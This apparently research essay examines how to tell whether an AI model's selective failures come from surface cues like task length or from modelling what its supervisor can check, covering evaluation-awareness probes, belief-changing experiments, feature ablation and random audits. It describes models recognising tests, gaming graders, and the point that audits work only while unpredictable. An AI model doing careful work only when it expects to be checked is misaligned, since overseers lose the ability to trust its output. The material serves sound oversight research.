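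The most informative tasks are long and checkable or short and uncheckable, but ordinary data contains few of them. They made up only 120 of the 1,000 solutions in the earlier example, so researchers will usually have to build more. A long, checkable task could be a report on a dataset in which they have planted errors, so that the grader has a list of what the report should mention. A short, uncheckable task could be a one-line specialist question from someone who doesn't know the field. The experiment needn't be large. With 100 tasks per group, the difference between a 10% and a 40% failure rate is more than five times its standard error.

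The groups also have to be equally difficult for the model. A model that gives up when its chance of success looks low will fail on hard tasks in every group, and if most of the hard tasks are long, length will look like the trigger. Training a copy of the model on correct answers would show whether it could do better on each group.

The model also needs some way to tell what its supervisor can check. Otherwise, even a model that tracks its supervisor will treat the groups alike. But the model may get that information from another surface feature, so the crossed design can rule out length without ruling out every other cue.

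### A crossed design in research on evaluation awareness

Researchers have used this design to study evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that someone is testing it. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) trained linear probes on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to distinguish test questions from ordinary requests. In the usual training data, the test questions come from benchmarks with rigid formats, such as multiple choice, and the ordinary requests come from logs of real chats, so format and context always go together.

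Devbunova added the two missing groups. The first was chat requests that a language model had rewritten in benchmark format. The second was test questions in casual form, for which Devbunova used opening lines from a dialogue test. The table gives the percentage of each group that the probes classified as tests.

| Training data for the probe | Benchmark questions | Casual test questions | Casual user requests | User requests in benchmark format |
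|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual contrast | 98.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.5% |
| Format separated from context | 98.5% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 7.2% |

The first probe had learned to recognise a format. Length doesn't explain its mistakes, because Devbunova matched the lengths of its two training groups. Tone doesn't explain them either, because rewriting the user requests in formal academic language without changing their structure had almost no effect.

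The second probe did much better, but its test prompts came from the same four sources as its training prompts. Breaking one correlation removed one shortcut, but the probe may instead have learned to recognise the dialogue test, whose opening lines contain little to suggest that anyone is testing a model. It also classified none of the prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench as tests, although researchers built both sets of harmful requests to test models.

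Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, asked 37 open models to judge whether chat transcripts came from tests. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best model scored 0.714 and people scored 0.819. On Devbunova's crossed data, the best score was 0.622, and several models that had done well on the transcripts fell to about chance. Some of these models labelled more than 90% of benchmark questions as tests, but they also labelled nearly all of the user requests in benchmark format as tests.

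The models' activations seem to contain more information than their answers. In one experiment, a Gemma 2 model had to judge whether it was under its developer's oversight. When Nayan and colleagues added text about testing and training to the questions, its accuracy fell from 57.5% to 33.8%, but a probe trained on the original questions still scored 0.99. They conclude that the change disrupted the model's answers and left its internal representation intact. However, they added the same text to every question, so the probe could still use any surface difference between the two kinds of question. A simpler type of probe stayed near chance.

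Their probes on the crossed data are a better test. In ten Gemma models, the best layer scored between 0.63 and 0.75. Choosing the best of many layers inflates these scores, and the average across layers was only 0.46 to 0.60. They also pushed a Llama model's activations towards "test", which raised the success rate of harmful requests by 7.5 percentage points, while a random push of the same size did not. This shows that the direction affects behaviour, but it might still represent format. In a small Gemma model, some of the features closest to the probe's direction responded to digits and capital letters.

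These two studies suggest that the same model can contain both a format artifact and a real signal. The artifact is well established and explains most of what the models say about being tested. The evidence for a signal that survives a change of format is weaker. The same could be true of selective failure, so evidence that a model responds to length doesn't rule out that it also models its supervisor. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) makes a similar comparison for agents. It uses tasks from the institute's own work with Claude Code to separate the effect of the task from that of the environment.

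### Changing what the model believes about its supervisor

A more direct test for a model of the supervisor is to change only what the AI is told about who will check its work, as the notices to DeepSeek v4 Pro did. If the AI's failures depend only on the length or topic of the task, such a notice should make no difference.

A test that changes the actual supervisor must also give the model information about the change, because otherwise the model can't respond to it. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) regrades responses from models trained with a flawed grader, this time without the flaw. A response that passes only the flawed grader depends on the flaw, but regrading doesn't show whether the model knew about it.

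A notice can also change behaviour without the model considering what the supervisor can catch. The model may read it as a request for more care, or it may resemble phrases that went with careful answers in training. Nayan and colleagues added different sentences to harmful requests and measured how often 35 models complied. A sentence saying that a grader would assess the response lowered average compliance from 18.0% to 13.2%, and one saying that the situation was real lowered it to 12.2%. The first drop therefore doesn't establish that the models were responding to supervision. An experiment needs control notices that sound similar but don't affect what the supervisor can catch.

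Models may also recognise the notice as part of an experiment. In one example from Højmark and colleagues, GPT-5.5 read that graders and users preferred different coding styles, treated this as a test, and followed the users. This is one reason they changed models' beliefs by training on invented documents instead of stating them in the prompt.

Their experiments concerned what graders reward, but the method could be adapted to what graders notice. One copy of a model would train on documents saying that graders compare long reports with the raw data and barely look at short answers, and another copy would train on documents saying the reverse. Both copies would then do the same tasks. If they responded only to length, they would behave the same way. The documents should describe only the graders, because the copies might imitate any AI behavior the documents described.

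Højmark and colleagues tested their method on models they had trained to please a particular party. The method can go wrong when the documents describe only one party's preferences, because behaviour then changed by about the same amount whichever party it was. For example, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that EU law required a certain coding style, inferred that the leadership would endorse the law, and adopted the style. Using documents that gave two parties opposite preferences mostly solved the problem.

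A similar inference could spoil a test of what graders notice. If a model learns that graders check long reports closely, it might infer that users care about long reports and work harder on them for the users' sake. The documents would therefore also have to state that users care equally about both kinds of work.

Finding no change can also mislead. On some tasks, the models in these experiments often failed to recall what the documents had taught them, so a model that does track its supervisor could behave the same way in both copies.

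### Editing the cue

Researchers can also change the cue while keeping the content and the supervisor fixed. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) did this in *One Bias After Another* with reward models, which had to choose between a correct and an incorrect answer to a school maths question. A language model made the correct answers wordier, raising their average length from 171 to 477 words, while the incorrect answers stayed the same.

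An older reward model picked the correct answer no more often than chance when that answer was its normal length, but usually picked it when the answer was wordy. Anyone who tested only the wordy versions would have thought the model could judge maths. Several newer reward models were less likely to pick the correct answer when it was wordy. In another experiment, opening the correct answer with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" lowered accuracy by 22.6% on average.

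These edits change the answers that a supervisor judges. To study selective failure, researchers would instead edit the request and measure the quality of the model's work, as Murray and colleagues did when they gave logic questions the layout of a data-extraction task. The edit has to leave the work as easy to check as before. Asking for one page instead of twenty shortens the task, but it also gives the supervisor much less to check. If the suspected cue is the length of the request, it would be safer to add irrelevant background and ask for the same output.

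An edit may also fail to change the cue the model uses. *CoLD* (2025), which studies models that grade steps of mathematical reasoning, attributes their length bias partly to features that accompany length, such as redundant phrasing. If a model responds to those features, changing only the word count may have no effect, and researchers could wrongly reject the surface explanation.

The opposite mistake can happen if a model uses length to infer whether its reader will check. A model that represents its reader may have learned that readers rarely check long reports. Shortening the task then changes its estimate of what the reader will notice, so its behaviour changes just as it would if it responded to length directly.

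Researchers can separate these possibilities by varying task length and telling the model who will check its work. Suppose a model fails on 40% of long tasks and 10% of short ones when it isn't told who will check. Researchers then tell it that an expert with a full answer key will check everything. If the failure rate on long tasks stays at 40%, the model is responding directly to length or doesn't believe the statement. If the rate falls to 10%, the failures depend on what the model expects the checker to catch. If it falls to 25%, the model may be responding to both length and the expected check, or it may only partly believe the statement.

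Another test is to tell the model that nobody will check its work. If the model was using a task's length to infer whether its work could be checked, it should now fail on 40% of short tasks too. If it considers its reader only on long tasks, it should still fail on 10% of short ones.

### Removing the cue's internal feature

Another test removes the cue from the network's activations and measures which failures remain. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier on biographies in which every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman, so gender predicted the labels as well as profession did. They then used sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activations into many features that people can often interpret, to find 67 features that contributed to the classifier's decisions. They judged 55 of these irrelevant to profession and switched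 them off. The table shows results on biographies with equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

| Classifier | Accuracy on profession | Accuracy on gender | Accuracy on profession in the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features removed | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| Features removed, then retrained on the original data | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
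| Trained on correct labels for the balanced groups | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

After the removal, the classifier's decisions predicted gender only slightly better than guessing. Researchers could also remove the features that represent length from a model that fails selectively. If the failures on long work disappeared, length would be part of the cause.

The failures that remain after removing a surface cue also help show how many the cue caused. Fein and colleagues removed the direction that represents length from five reward models, then used the models to pick the best of 64 answers to each maths question. The average correlation between length and reward fell from 0.076 to 0.007, but the accuracy of the chosen answers rose only from 62.1% to 62.8%, so length was responsible for few of the mistakes on this task.

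Failures can also remain because the surface cue was only partly removed, and researchers might then wrongly attribute them to a model of the supervisor. The autoencoders that Marks and colleagues used left 1% to 15% of the variation in the activations unexplained. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) repeated the biography experiment with more specialised autoencoders and found relevant features that general ones had missed. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) presents a training method for reducing length bias. The correlation between length and reward was 0.533 with standard training and still 0.468 with this method.

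Suppressing the parts of a network that correlate with a cue may barely change its behaviour. In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) held constant the activity of neurons that correlated with length and four other style features. In one reward model, accuracy on pairs where the better answer was shorter rose only from 77.9% to 78.0%. Subtracting a penalty for length instead raised it to 85.1%, so the model's preference for long answers had largely survived the suppression.

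Some features may be impossible to remove cleanly. Fein and colleagues tried to stop reward models from favouring answers that agree with a user's suggestion, but they could not reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without side effects, such as less agreement with correct ones. An AI's model of its supervisor could be just as hard to separate from useful knowledge about what the reader needs.

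If a model uses length to infer what its supervisor can check, removing the length cue will reduce its failures even though it also relies on a representation of the supervisor. To distinguish this from reliance on length alone, researchers would therefore have to remove that representation as well. Højmark and colleagues cite a related experiment by Anthropic on Claude Fable 5. Linear probes showed that the model represented training environments differently depending on how easy they were to exploit. Steering its activations against its representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its reward in training.

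This is close to direct evidence that a model represents its grader and uses that representation. But easily exploited environments may also differ from others in subject or layout, so the probes that separated them need the same format controls as probes for evaluation awareness.

The method also depends on a person recognising which features don't belong. A feature for gendered language is easy to recognise, but one for "a careful reader would accept this" might look almost the same as one for "this is correct", because the two match on everything people can check.

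### Remedies for each cause

| Remedy | If the model follows a surface cue | If the model tracks its supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable labels for both long and short work | Should work | Works only if the model can't tell which tasks have reliable labels |
| More long tasks that the supervisor can already check | Should work | Fails |
| Accurate audits of randomly chosen tasks | Should work if frequent enough | Works only while the model can't predict the audits |

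In the biography experiment, the classifier trained on correct labels for all four groups reached 93.0% accuracy on profession, which shows how well reliable labels can work against a cue. Such labels are hard to get for long tasks that the ordinary supervisor can't check, because someone else has to do the checking.

It takes less work to break the correlation by adding long tasks that the supervisor can already check. The added examples should include both good and bad work, or the model may learn the opposite bias. Fein and colleagues found such a bias in the newer reward models, whose developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for length. These models sometimes preferred short wrong answers to long correct ones.

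Adjusting the scores for length can overshoot too. Shinoda and colleagues tested a method that estimates how much of each score is due to length and subtracts that amount. For one reward model, accuracy rose from 49.8% to 80.1% when the wrong answer had the more elaborate style, but fell from 88.4% to 59.6% when the right answer did. Overall accuracy stayed at 71.3%. Changing the training loss is also risky, because the confidence loss could reinforce a habit the student has already learned from a cue.

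As in the worked example, adding such tasks doesn't change a model that tracks its supervisor. Højmark and colleagues make a similar point about broader training data. A model that correctly predicts what the grader wants earns full reward, so training doesn't penalise it.

Reliable labels on work the supervisor cannot check expose such a model's mistakes, but the model may learn to be careful only on the tasks that experts label. Højmark and colleagues cite earlier work in which alignment training generalised significantly less well when the model was more aware of its graders.

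Random audits don't require the developer to know the cue. In the earlier reward example, an honest report earned 0.70 on average and a low-effort imitation earned 0.80. Suppose an audit passes only 5% of imitations and scores honest reports as before. Auditing one report in seven then lowers the average reward for imitation to 0.69, so honest work earns more whether the model follows a cue or uses a model of its supervisor.

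This works only if the model can't recognise the audited reports. A model that tracks its supervisor could also return to imitation after training if it learned that the audits had stopped, so the developer would have to keep auditing in deployment.

Audits should sample from all of the model's work, because a developer who audits only long reports will miss failures that follow some other cue. But random audits are a slow way to find out which explanation is right. If short, uncheckable tasks make up 4% of the work, an audit of 100 tasks will include only about four of them. Audits also can't correct failures that the auditor would miss, so the developer needs a better supervisor for those tasks, whatever the cause.
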